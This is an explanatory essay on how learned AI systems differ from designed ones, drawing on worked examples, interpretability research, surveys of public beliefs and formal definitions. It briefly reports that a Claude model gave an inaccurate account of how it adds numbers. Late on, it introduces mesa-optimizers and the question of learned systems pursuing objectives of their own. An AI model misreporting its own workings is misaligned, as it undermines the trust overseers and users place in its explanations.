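# Explaining to non-experts how trained AI systems differ from programmed ones

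## What is the difference between a designed system and a learned one?

Most computer programs do what a programmer wrote down. A payroll program deducts tax at a certain rate because somebody typed in that rate, and a lift stops at the third floor because somebody specified what the button does. In the AI systems that came into wide use in the 2020s, such as chatbots and image generators, the behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, which a training process adjusts until the system does well on examples. Teachers, journalists and companies now have to explain this difference to people with no technical background, which is awkward partly because both kinds of system run on ordinary computers and look much alike from the outside.

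A *designed system* behaves according to rules or parts that people specified. A *learned system* behaves according to numbers that a computer adjusted automatically, using examples or feedback. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei writes that a video-game character speaks a line, or a delivery app lets the customer tip the driver, because a human programmed it to. But when a language model summarises a financial document, he writes, nobody can say precisely why it produces one word rather than another. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so the systems he describes include his own company's.

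### One spam filter, built twice

Suppose an office wants to block junk mail and can identify it using only two words, "free" and "meeting". In the designed version, a programmer writes one rule that blocks any message containing "free" unless it also contains "meeting". Anyone who reads the rule can predict how the filter will treat the next message. If the filter sorts a message wrongly, the fault is in that rule, and a programmer can correct it there.

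The learned version holds two numbers, which engineers call weights, one for each word, instead of a rule about either word. Every message becomes a pair of inputs, one for each word, set to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The filter multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and blocks the message if the score is above 0. Both weights start at 0, so the filter blocks nothing at first.

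A person then supplies messages together with the correct answers, 1 for "block" and 0 for "deliver". After each mistake the training program makes one correction:

new weights = old weights + (correct answer − given answer) × input

Three messages are enough.

| Message | Input (free, meeting) | Score | Given answer | Correct answer | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam with "free" | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
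| Wanted mail with both words | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, −1) |
| Spam with "free" | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, −1) |

The middle step is clumsy. Both words were present when the filter went wrong, so the formula subtracts 1 from both weights, which erases what the first step had achieved for "free". The last message restores it. The weights are now 1 for "free" and −1 for "meeting", and nobody typed in either number. A message with only "free" scores 1, one with both words or neither scores 0, and one with only "meeting" scores −1. Only the score of 1 is above the threshold, so the learned filter now agrees with the written rule on every possible message.

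The programmer wrote the correction formula, which contains nothing about which word is suspicious. If the same program trains on the opposite examples (spam with "meeting", wanted mail with both words, spam with "meeting" again), the weights finish at (−1, 1) without any change to the code. The filter then blocks messages containing "meeting" unless they also contain "free".

Frank Rosenblatt developed this procedure in 1957, according to Adams's Princeton lecture notes, *Linear Classification with Perceptrons*. (Adams writes the two answers as −1 and +1, which only doubles the size of each step.) If some setting of the weights sorts all the examples correctly, and the steps are small enough, training will eventually reach such a setting. If no such setting exists, training may never settle. One example is the rule "block mail that contains exactly one of the two words". To block mail with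 only one of the words, each weight would have to be above 0, but to let through mail with both, their sum could not be above 0. No pair of weights can meet both conditions. A programmer could write that rule in a minute, but this filter could never learn it, because the person who designed it chose a form of calculation that cannot express it.

A *model* is the trained part of an AI system, made up of a fixed calculation and its learned numbers. In the toy example, the calculation is "multiply, add, compare with 0" and the numbers are (1, −1). Each learned number is called a *parameter*, or weight. *Training* means repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the model scores better on a chosen objective, which in the toy example is the number of messages it sorts correctly.

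### From two weights to billions

To get past the limits of a single small filter, engineers connect many simple units in layers, forming a neural network. Like the filter, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the result to the next layer. Training determines what each layer responds to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, gives the example of an image model. The model's early layers might come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper ones combine these into faces or objects.

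A language model is a neural network whose basic training objective is to predict the next token in a text. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, carries out the whole procedure in 200 lines of code that run on a laptop in about a minute. It uses about 32,000 first names as data, and its model has 4,192 parameters, which start as small random numbers. For each position in a name, the model gives a probability to each of 27 symbols, which are the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. The program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the symbol that came next. The penalty is 0 if that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

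The computer adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For each weight, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the penalty, and by how much. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process with the next example.

The spam filter's correction is a cruder version of this. It changes the weights only after an outright mistake, whereas gradient descent can adjust them after almost any example, because a predicted probability is hardly ever perfect. In Karpathy's run, the average penalty starts near 3.3, the level expected from pure guessing among 27 symbols, and falls to about 2.37 over 1,000 steps. This means the typical probability given to the correct symbol rises from under 4 per cent to about 9. That modest gain is enough for the model to produce plausible inventions such as "karia" and "vialan".

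Commercial language models work on the same principle but are much larger. Karpathy says they have hundreds of billions of parameters and train on trillions of tokens of text, using thousands of specialised chips for months, but that the core algorithm is the same. This training produces a base model, which continues documents and is not yet a chatbot. Further training, called *post-training*, makes it follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. Developers first continue the same training on selected conversations instead of web pages. Then people, another model or a checking program score the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The public product also includes programmed parts around the model, such as content filters.

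Post-training gives developers far more influence over behaviour than training on bulk text does, but it is still training. The developer supplies examples and scores, and the computer changes the numbers.

### What engineers write, and what they do not

The short file that Karpathy published makes the division of labour unusually easy to see, because everything a person wrote is on the page:

- the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation: how many layers, how wide, and what each does with its inputs;
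- the objective, which takes up a couple of lines;
- the training code, a loop that computes penalties and adjusts weights;
- the choice of data, in this case a link to a list of names.

The code contains neither the 4,192 final values nor any statement that names often begin with a consonant or that "q" tends to go with "u", though the trained model's output reflects both patterns. If the same code is run on a list of city names, it will produce city names.

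Other insiders draw the boundary in nearly the same place. Amodei says developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, adds the objective and the starting values of the parameters. OpenAI writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

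Engineers don't write a learned system's weights or the procedures that those weights encode. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Researchers examined the internal calculations of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its exact last digit, which then combined to give 95. No engineer had supplied this method, and it was neither a memorised table of sums nor the method that children learn at school. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model's explanations of arithmetic imitate ones that people wrote, while its actual method developed in training without any such guide. The finding needs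 some caution, since Anthropic was studying its own product with its own tools, which it says capture only a fraction of the computation and may distort what they capture.

### Why two weights are readable and billions are not

The weights (1, −1) are easy to understand because a person chose the inputs. Each weight belongs to a familiar word, and the system only adds the weights together, so a reader can quickly translate them back into "block 'free' unless 'meeting' is there too".

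Anyone who has a large network's file can see its weights just as easily, but can't translate them into an explanation. Reading a hundred billion weights at one per second would take more than 3,000 years, and worse, the reader would learn little from it. Most weights connect one intermediate quantity to another, and nobody chose or named those quantities, so a weight of 0.013 between two of them has no meaning by itself. According to OpenAI, each neuron (one of the simple units) in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do many different jobs at once.

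So "nobody understands these systems" is too strong. According to Trott, developers know the objective, the arithmetic and the final weights, but not how those weights together produce a given behaviour, or why learning to predict words should produce abilities that nobody trained for directly. Some researchers think what is known is enough. Trott reports that a reviewer of one of his manuscripts saw no need for further research because such models were already more or less understood. He disagrees, and the addition example supports his view, since Anthropic knew all the arithmetic that a model performs but did not know from this how the model adds.

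With effort, researchers can recover some of these procedures. OpenAI trained small models under a constraint that forced most weights to be 0, so that each neuron kept only a few dozen connections. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in computer code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers isolated a handful of connections that did this. One part detects a quotation mark, another classifies it as single or double, and a later step copies the type to the end. These connections still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted only these connections. This is about as close as anyone has come to reading a language model the way one reads the spam filter, and it covers one very small skill. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a member of the team calls such models extremely expensive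 to train and thinks the method is unlikely ever to produce a leading commercial model directly. For ordinary models, Anthropic reported in March 2025 that making sense of what its tools showed for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

### A habit that nobody wrote

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025. In a designed system, an engineer would search the code for the line that caused the habit, but these models had no such line.

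OpenAI's staff found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". They then compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style had scored the outputs with creatures higher. People had chosen that reward without noticing this side effect. The habit also spread to responses where the personality was switched off, with mentions rising by nearly the same proportion. In OpenAI's description, staff traced the cause by examining outputs, scores and training data, without reading it from the model's weights.

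The company's repair was also indirect: it dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so staff gave the trained model a written instruction not to mention goblins when used in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

### The three claims

A general audience needs very little of this detail. An explanation of the contrast succeeds to the extent that it gets three claims across.

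1. **The behaviour came from training, not from written rules.** No programmer typed the −1, the two-track addition or the goblins.
2. **So nobody can simply read off why the system does what it does.** "Simply" matters here. Researchers can investigate a model from outside, as with the goblins, or from inside, as with the quotation marks, but they have to investigate.
3. **People still chose the data, the objective and the use.** Somebody labelled the office's mail and decided that the filter should block messages at all, and somebody at OpenAI set the reward that favoured the creatures. A listener who takes in only the other two claims may conclude that no one is answerable for what a learned system does.

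## What do people believe before anyone explains it to them?

Before hearing those three claims, most people already have a *mental model* of AI, a working picture of how it operates that they use to predict what it will do. Surveys give only a patchy view of these mental models because few have asked how people think AI works. Pollsters usually ask whether people use AI, fear it or want governments to regulate it.

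### Two questions about how chatbots work

The most direct evidence comes from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm. Their write-up dealt mainly with attitudes, but they released the full dataset. The education scholar Punya Mishra used it in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) to examine the answers to the questions about how AI works.

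When asked what a chatbot is for, 86 per cent of respondents correctly chose writing and answering questions with text, over playing video games, controlling robots or managing spreadsheets. Far fewer knew how chatbots do this. The table lists the answer options for that question, in Mishra's wording, with the share of respondents who picked each.

| Topic of the question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
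| How AI systems learn to write | "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles" (correct) | 39% |
| | "programmers wrote down rules for how to write" | 33% |
| | "people typed in answers to millions of questions" | 23% |
| What AI does when it responds to a prompt | "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" (correct) | 28% |
| | "looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
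| | following "a script of prewritten responses" | 21% |
| | a human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

The shares for the first question add up to 95 per cent, and Mishra does not account for the rest.

If everyone had guessed blindly, each of the four answers would have drawn about 25 per cent. The 28 per cent who chose next-word guessing are within the poll's margin of error (3.2 points) of that figure. But the respondents as a whole were not choosing at random, since 45 per cent chose the database and only 6 per cent chose the hidden human. Many of them had in mind something like a filing system.

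More people correctly answered the question about how AI learns than the one about how it responds, so at least 11 per cent of the sample must have got the first right and the second wrong. A person could easily give both answers if they believed that the machine read most of the internet, stored what it read, and now looks up the relevant page.

Graduates and frequent users did better than others on the learning question, and the youngest adults did best of all, while older people leaned towards written rules. Experience made no visible difference to answers on the second question, where 27 per cent of regular users answered correctly and 44 per cent chose the database. Non-users were slightly more likely than users (52 per cent against 49) to know that an AI "hallucinates" when it states invented things as fact, though the gap is too small to support a conclusion. Still, it is hard to see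 why practice alone would teach anyone the mechanism, since a very good lookup system would also give a fluent answer within seconds of a typed question.

### Hearing about AI and knowing how it works

Public awareness of AI has grown quickly. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). They found that 48 per cent had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 per cent in 2022. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28 per cent in August 2024 to 44 per cent.

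Most of the rise in general awareness came before 2025, when the figure had already reached 47 per cent. Awareness may have levelled off. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of US adults in February and March, and 76 per cent in June and July, had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

Pew also asked people which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, and 7 per cent mentioned images and videos. Only 3 per cent said search engines, which is a little odd because the most popular account of what a chatbot does in the Searchlight poll comes close to describing a search engine. People seem to think of chatbots as a new technology but assume they work much like an older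 one.

These awareness figures measure exposure, so they cannot show whether people's knowledge of how AI works has improved since August 2025. The Searchlight poll's results for regular users give little reason to assume that this knowledge has grown as fast as exposure.

### What a list of answers can hide

Multiple-choice results need careful reading because respondents can choose only from the answers the pollster thought of. "People typed in answers to millions of questions" counts as wrong, but people do supply examples and scores in post-training, so a well-informed respondent might hesitate over it. The correct answer to the same question contains the word "read", which would also appeal to a misinformed respondent who pictures a studious machine with a mind of its own.

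The database answer is ambiguous too, because many chatbots now search the web before replying. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts tools for examining a model's internal workings to non-expert audiences, addresses this by describing a chatbot in its test questions that "cannot search the web or use other lookup tools". Someone who still chooses the database answer is mistaken about the model itself.

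Some people have no view. The four shares for the second Searchlight question add up to 100 per cent, so nobody is recorded as answering "don't know". A German knowledge test with a representative sample did offer that answer, and a high proportion of people chose it for every statement, according to *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*. So the 45 per cent who chose the database probably include some who had never thought about it and picked the most familiar-sounding option. The German respondents who did take a position made different mistakes from the American ones, partly because they saw different statements. Almost half of the sample wrongly believed that the quality of AI-written text depends only on the training data, and many thought that language models have learned to understand language as a human does.

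Open questions don't suggest answers to respondents, but the replies are harder to count. For *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence*, Mertala and Fagerlund (2023) collected written answers from 195 pupils aged 12 and 13 in ten school classes. The pupils described what they thought AI means, where it is, how it works and why people use it, then listed words they associated with it. Mertala and Fagerlund read each pupil's answers together, because a reply such as "it works with reason" might refer to a robot or to a person. They found three kinds of misconception.

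- **A humanlike AI (35 pupils, 18 per cent).** These pupils wrote of robots that can think, of an AI with emotions and a personality, or of a "species".
- **A machine with pre-installed knowledge or intelligence (12 pupils, 6 per cent).** In this view somebody puts the knowledge into the machine beforehand. One pupil stated outright that "AI is not learnt knowledge".
- **Something other than technology (10 pupils, 5 per cent).** Some took AI to mean thinking before you act, and others took it to mean pretending to know things.

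The last group makes more sense in Finnish, where the word for AI, *tekoäly*, joins *äly* (intelligence) to *teko*, which can mean either "artificial" or "an act". The word for a computer, *tietokone*, literally means "knowledge machine", and Mertala and Fagerlund suspect it encourages the idea of pre-installed knowledge.

Most of the pupils fell into none of these groups. Thirty-two could not say what AI means or how it works, and several others described parts of it quite well. The sample was not representative, and the pupils answered in spring 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the percentages describe only these ten classes. The study is more useful for the range of ideas it found. The most common misconception when children used their own words was the humanlike machine, but it was not among the answers offered in either of the Searchlight questions on mechanism, so those questions could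 not have detected it.

Phrasing can also steer answers to open questions. Mertala and Fagerlund point to an earlier study in which researchers asked children to draw or write their ideas about how one could teach a computer. A child who reads that instruction learns from it, before answering, that computers can be taught.

### Four beliefs, and what each predicts when a chatbot is wrong

Leaving aside the pupils who did not take AI for a technology, the mistaken answers in these studies come down to four beliefs:

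- programmers wrote rules for the behaviour;
- the machine holds stored answers;
- a hidden human writes the replies;
- the machine has a humanlike mind.

The differences between them matter most when the system makes a mistake.

Most Americans already know that AI makes mistakes. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that 74 per cent agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive. Only 51 per cent answered the Searchlight poll's question about hallucination correctly, but that question also tested whether people knew the jargon. People are less likely to know why AI makes these errors.

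In a good test case from *PatchLens*, a chatbot with no web access cites a court case that does not exist. The model produced the citation by predicting likely text, just as it produces true statements, so no particular part of it malfunctioned. Each of the four beliefs suggests a different explanation and a different prediction of what will happen next. The surveys did not ask people for such predictions, so what follows is mostly inferred from the beliefs themselves, with some support from interviews.

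Someone who thinks a chatbot follows written rules will treat the invented case as a bug. They will assume that a programmer made a mistake, and that another programmer can find the line and correct it so the chatbot never does it again. If the false answer is offensive or politically slanted, they may also think somebody intended it. *Using large language models to support pre-service teachers mathematical reasoning* lists, among possible misconceptions, the idea that a model's statement reflects its creators' beliefs or intentions. The list comes from theory, and the paper calls for a survey of what students believe, so it cannot show how many trainee teachers think this way. Lawmakers sometimes make a similar assumption, that an engineer programmed a behaviour they dislike.

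How common the belief is depends on the question. In the Searchlight sample, one third chose written rules when asked how AI systems learn, and one fifth chose a prewritten script when asked how they respond. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 41.5 per cent agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33 per cent disagreed, even though the researchers had already shown everyone a short description of generative AI as a technology that learns patterns from existing data. Some of those who agreed may have meant only that a chatbot does nothing until somebody types a request.

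People who believe that the machine looks up stored answers would diagnose the error differently. They would suppose that the database contains a wrong or outdated entry, or that the machine fetched the wrong one, and that the remedy is to correct the entry. Until then, they would expect the same question always to get the same answer, and a question that the database does not cover to get none. The invented court case is hard to reconcile with this belief, because a database cannot return a record that nobody put into it. People who know a little about training can keep the belief by supposing that the model found the false case in its training data and repeated it. *PatchLens* lists this explanation among its wrong answers. It is tempting, and would also appeal to the many Germans who thought that the quality of the text depends on the data alone.

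There is some evidence of how people act on the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers. For *Where Information Comes From*, CNTI, a research centre concerned with news and technology, interviewed adults in the United States and India who use chatbots at least once a week. One Indian user described chatbots as "nothing but a library". Many interviewees took the presence of linked sources as a guarantee of accuracy and seldom opened the links. They often worried that the chatbot's material was old or incomplete, as they might with a library's collection. Some tried to prevent mistakes by telling the chatbot to use only "verified" references, which would make sense if it were searching a catalogue. Because the interviewees were selected users, the interviews show that some people reason this way but not how many.

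People who believe a hidden human writes the replies would blame the false citation on an employee's ignorance, carelessness or dishonesty. They would also expect answers to slow down at busy times and a complaint to a supervisor to help. Only 6 per cent of the Searchlight sample, about 140 people, chose this explanation, and even that may overstate how many believe it. Each of the absurd answers to the easy question about what chatbots do also drew 4 or 5 per cent, which suggests that a few respondents were clicking carelessly or joking. Explainers can probably spend the least time on this belief.

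People who picture a chatbot as a humanlike mind think it can lie, get confused or misunderstand the question. They will expect it to know, at some level, that the court case is false, to admit this under questioning, and to learn from being told off. They will also tend to believe its account of how it went wrong. That trust is misplaced, as Claude showed when it wrongly described how it adds numbers.

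CNTI also found traces of this picture. Interviewees often assumed that a chatbot had "read" and "understood" the pages it linked to. When it made a mistake, they corrected it and carried on, showing more patience than they did with news media. Words like "think" and "know" are weak evidence by themselves, because some interviewees used them as shorthand. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a much less friendly reaction, found in research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical replies. Novices took such a reply as something the model had done of its own accord, and found it uncanny and frightening. People with a background in computer science, or long experience of language models, treated it as an error and moved on.

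Few people apply one belief consistently. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 65 per cent agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, which sounds like a view about an agent with a mind. But 41.5 per cent agreed that such systems can only do what humans tell them, so at least 7 per cent of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Only 26 per cent agreed that these systems can distinguish true from false, so many of those who would hold the systems responsible do not credit them with much judgement.

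How hard these beliefs are to change depends partly on how firmly people hold them, which choosing an answer from a list does not show. Only 18 per cent of the Finnish pupils rated their knowledge of AI as good, and Mertala and Fagerlund conclude that most of the misconceptions were superficial and should not be difficult to correct. Adults may be more confident. In a Northeastern University (2023) survey of 1,001 Americans, 68 per cent agreed that they understood how AI works from media reports, although only 31 per cent had ever used a program such as ChatGPT.

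## Why do formal definitions fail to get the difference across?

Textbooks, courses and laws usually introduce AI with a definition. Four well-known definitions (a popular slogan, a textbook formula, a statute and a pair of research terms) are mostly compatible with the four mistaken beliefs about chatbots, so readers who hold one of these beliefs could accept the definition and keep the belief.

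### "Without being explicitly programmed"

According to Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning*, the common definition of machine learning is the study of how to give computers "the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed". Brown (2021), in *Machine learning, explained*, credits almost the same words to Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher whose 1950s program learned to play checkers (draughts).

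Samuel's paper on that program does not contain the sentence. In the closest passage, he hopes that programming computers to learn from experience "should eventually eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort". A 2004 tutorial by the computer scientist Koza attributes to Samuel a question about how computers can learn to solve problems "without being explicitly programmed", so the definition may have started as a paraphrase.

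The paraphrase lost some of the original meaning. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) wrote that "a computer can be programmed so that it will learn", which on its face is nearly the opposite of the slogan. His appendix lists routines totaling about 6,800 instructions, all written by people. A newcomer who knows that AI companies employ programmers has good reason to think the slogan is false.

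People programmed all but a small part of Samuel's program. To rate a board position, the program multiplied terms, such as the number of exposed pieces, by weights and added the results. Samuel and his helpers defined 38 of these terms, and the program used 16 at a time. During a game, it compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now got by looking several moves ahead. If the later score was higher, the program had undervalued the position, and it shifted weight towards the terms that had counted in the position's favour. It also replaced terms that seemed to contribute little with others from the list. Nobody programmed the weights or the final selection of terms, but people wrote everything else, including the 650 instructions that did the adjusting.

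Samuel also set the aim of the game by telling the program that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that if that one sign were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. This illustrates the third claim, that people still choose the objective, which the slogan leaves out.

In a passage collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel insists that a machine is no genie and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He writes that the intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them. The goblin habit at OpenAI is somewhat at odds with this view, because staff put in the reward that caused it but did not intend to get goblins. Still, it is odd that Samuel held nearly the opposite view to the one suggested by the phrase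 he is credited with, "without being explicitly programmed".

Even a listener who accepts the slogan gives up only one mistaken belief, that programmers wrote rules for the behaviour, and gets nothing to replace it. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a library can go on thinking so, since nobody programs the contents of a library. Someone who imagines a humanlike mind may even feel confirmed, because "learn" is the only word in the slogan that describes what the system does, and the learners most people know are children and pupils.

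Some versions describe what happens more accurately than the slogan does. *Arthur Samuel and the 'Frontier of Automation'* (2021) quotes a 1962 essay in which Samuel imagines an automatic way to test how well the current weights perform and a mechanism that alters them to improve the performance. Dietterich (1996), in *Machine Learning*, includes the human contribution, writing that a system's behaviour depends on both the framework that the programmer provides and the program's later experiences. But "weights" and "framework" mean little to people who have never seen an example of either.

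Experienced explainers seem to know that the slogan isn't enough on its own. Brown follows it with a comparison to baking, and the online course *What is machine learning* immediately tells the story of the checkers program.

### A program that only stores answers

Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) gives a more careful definition, which Imperial College London also uses. Given a class of tasks (T), a performance measure (P) and some experience (E), a program counts as learning when "its performance at tasks in T, as measured by P, improves with experience E". The University of Auckland's lecture slides *Machine Learning* (2017) apply this to a self-driving car. T is driving on a four-lane public highway, P is the average distance the car travels before a human overseer judges that it has made an error, and E is a recording of camera images and a human driver's steering commands.

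That is a clear account of a learned system. The trouble is that the definition also fits systems of a very different kind.

Suppose a help desk keeps receiving the same 100 questions. Its program looks up each question in a table, which starts empty, and gives the stored answer. If there isn't one, it replies "I don't know", and a member of staff types in the correct answer, which the program saves. Let T be answering these 100 questions, P the number the program gets right, and E the corrections from staff. The program scores 0 at the start, and each correction adds one point until it reaches 100. Its performance at T, as measured by P, has improved with E, so by Mitchell's definition it has learned.

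This program is a database, so a person who believes that chatbots look up their answers, as the largest group in the Searchlight poll did, can accept the whole definition without changing their mind.

Computer scientists have long known about this. Riddle (1999) pointed out in lecture notes that Mitchell's definition is broad enough to include rote learning, and even a database whose users update the entries. The Auckland slides repeated the remark 18 years later. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), which predates Mitchell's book, accepted the same consequence for its own definition and counted database systems among the earliest learning systems. But it also sorted learning systems by what they alter. A database system alters assertions (stored statements), while an adaptive control system alters parameters. That distinction would help a newcomer more than Mitchell's three letters do.

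The checkers paper illustrates the distinction, because Samuel built both kinds of learning and compared them. In what he called rote learning, the program saved board positions with their scores and looked them up when they came up again. By 1959 its tape held over 53,000 positions. In what he called learning by generalization, the program adjusted its weights and kept no record of old positions.

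The rote learner soon imitated the opening moves of master players and avoided most of the obvious traps at the end of a game, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that improving it significantly would take at least 20 times as many stored positions. The version with adjustable weights tended to open weakly but soon played a good middle game, and its memory use did not grow. Checkers games all start from the same position and then branch out, so stored positions are most useful near the beginning, whereas weights apply to any position, including new ones. Neither version was pure, since the rote learner also looked ahead and used a fixed scoring formula, but comparing them shows that Mitchell's definition leaves out how a system handles a case it has not met.

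With the right T and P, the definition can exclude the help desk's table, but enlarging T is not enough. If T grows to 10,000 questions, of which the table covers 100, the program's score still improves from 0 to 1 per cent. The table fails to meet the definition only if P ignores every question that staff have already answered. Engineers do test their systems in roughly this way, and Brown describes how they hold some data back from training to see how a model does on new material. But the definition does not mention this convention, and a newcomer could not guess it.

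The definition can also mislead readers about chatbots. It describes a program that improves with experience, but a chatbot improves during training, and its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. A reader who applies the definition to the chatbot they are using may conclude that it gets better with every conversation.

Mitchell's definition does leave room for human choices, because somebody has to decide on the task, the measure and the experience. According to Riddle's notes, the choice of the measure, P, is very important. A teacher could quite easily get from there to the third claim, but the definition doesn't state it explicitly.

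### A legal boundary in a different place

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system in Article 3(1) as "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". For explicit or implicit objectives, the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments".

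Much of this definition does little to distinguish one program from another. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, and much ordinary software takes inputs and produces outputs that influence something. The distinction therefore depends mostly on the word "infers".

Recital 12, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, groups some designed systems with learned ones. It excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", but it names both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that make inference possible. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, the system draws conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded.

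The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of the second family. In such a system, specialists write down facts and rules about diseases, and a program combines them to reach a conclusion about a patient. It is a designed system because people specified its contents, yet it can count as AI under the Act.

The guidelines also exclude some systems whose numbers come from data. One of their examples is a program that forecasts a share price by averaging past prices. Nobody typed in that average, but the Commission considers the method too simple to qualify. The legal definition therefore includes some designed systems and excludes some learned ones.

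The legal distinction can be hard to see in game-playing programs. The guidelines exclude a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula. Samuel's checkers program worked in much the same way before he added learning, so it would presumably fall outside the Act too. The version that adjusted its own weights is more likely to be covered, although someone playing against both might not notice the difference. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

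Someone who learned what AI is from Article 3(1) would be well prepared to ask whether a company has legal duties, but would not learn that a chatbot's behaviour comes from training. The word "infers" might also lead them to imagine a machine that reasons as a person does.

### Terms that need the idea first

AI safety researchers have a more exact vocabulary, much of it from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). An optimizer is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A base optimizer is an optimizer that searches through algorithms, which are called learned algorithms. A mesa-optimizer is a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer.

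In the spam filter with two weights, the training procedure is roughly the base optimizer. The learned algorithm multiplies the inputs by 1 and −1, adds the results, and compares the sum with 0. It doesn't search for anything, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer, and nothing else in the example could be one.

To follow these definitions, a reader must already accept that an automatic process can search for an algorithm and find one that nobody wrote, which a newcomer doesn't yet believe. The definitions build on the difference between designed and learned systems to address a further question, whether a trained system might pursue an objective of its own that differs from the one used in training. That suits the researchers Hubinger and colleagues wrote for, but an explainer who borrows the terms will have to teach the basic idea first. Listeners may also suppose that every learned system has goals,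 though the terms don't settle whether any particular one does.

### Why a definition can seem clear and teach little

Listeners seldom object to a formal definition. People often accept an explanation and believe they understand it until they have to use it.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) studied this overconfidence in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. In their first study, 16 Yale graduate students rated how well they understood each of 48 things, such as a zip or a cylinder lock, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings fell after they wrote detailed, step-by-step explanations of how a few of these things worked. Rozenblit and Keil named the effect the *illusion of explanatory depth* and found it again with other groups. It was strong for devices and for natural phenomena such as the tides, but much weaker for facts, procedures such as baking biscuits, and film plots, so general overconfidence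 alone does not explain it.

By this account, the two-thirds of Americans who told Northeastern University's pollsters that they understood how AI works may have been sincere. People who can repeat "it learns without being explicitly programmed" may feel the same confidence, and the gap in their understanding would show only when they were asked to explain what happens during the learning. The illusion could be weaker for chatbots, however, because Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge more when more of a device's parts were visible, and a chatbot shows its users only a text box.

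Michelene Chi's *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes* (2005) offers a possible reason why people settle on one wrong picture rather than another, which overconfidence does not explain. She argues that some misconceptions survive ordinary teaching because students put a process in the wrong category. She calls blood circulation a direct process, in which identifiable parts do particular jobs in order. Pupils can correct their mistakes about it by reading a good text. The spread of dye through water is an emergent process. Every molecule moves at random, before and after the dye has spread out, and the even colour is the net result. Students tend to say that the dye moves towards the clear water to even things out and stops when it has finished. If a teacher corrects one of these statements, students fit the correction into the same story because they have no other kind of story.

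In each of the common mistakes about chatbots, people imagine that a person, or something like a person, produces the answer on purpose. This might be a programmer who wrote the rules, an archivist who filled the database, an employee at a keyboard or a mind inside the machine. A definition that rules out one of them leaves people free to believe in the others. People would find it hard to believe that no such figure exists without some idea of how else useful behaviour could come about.

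However, training only partly fits Chi's category of emergent processes. The molecules in the water respond only to collisions, whereas in training every weight is changed according to a single measure of error that people chose. A lesson that called training wholly undirected would contradict the third claim.

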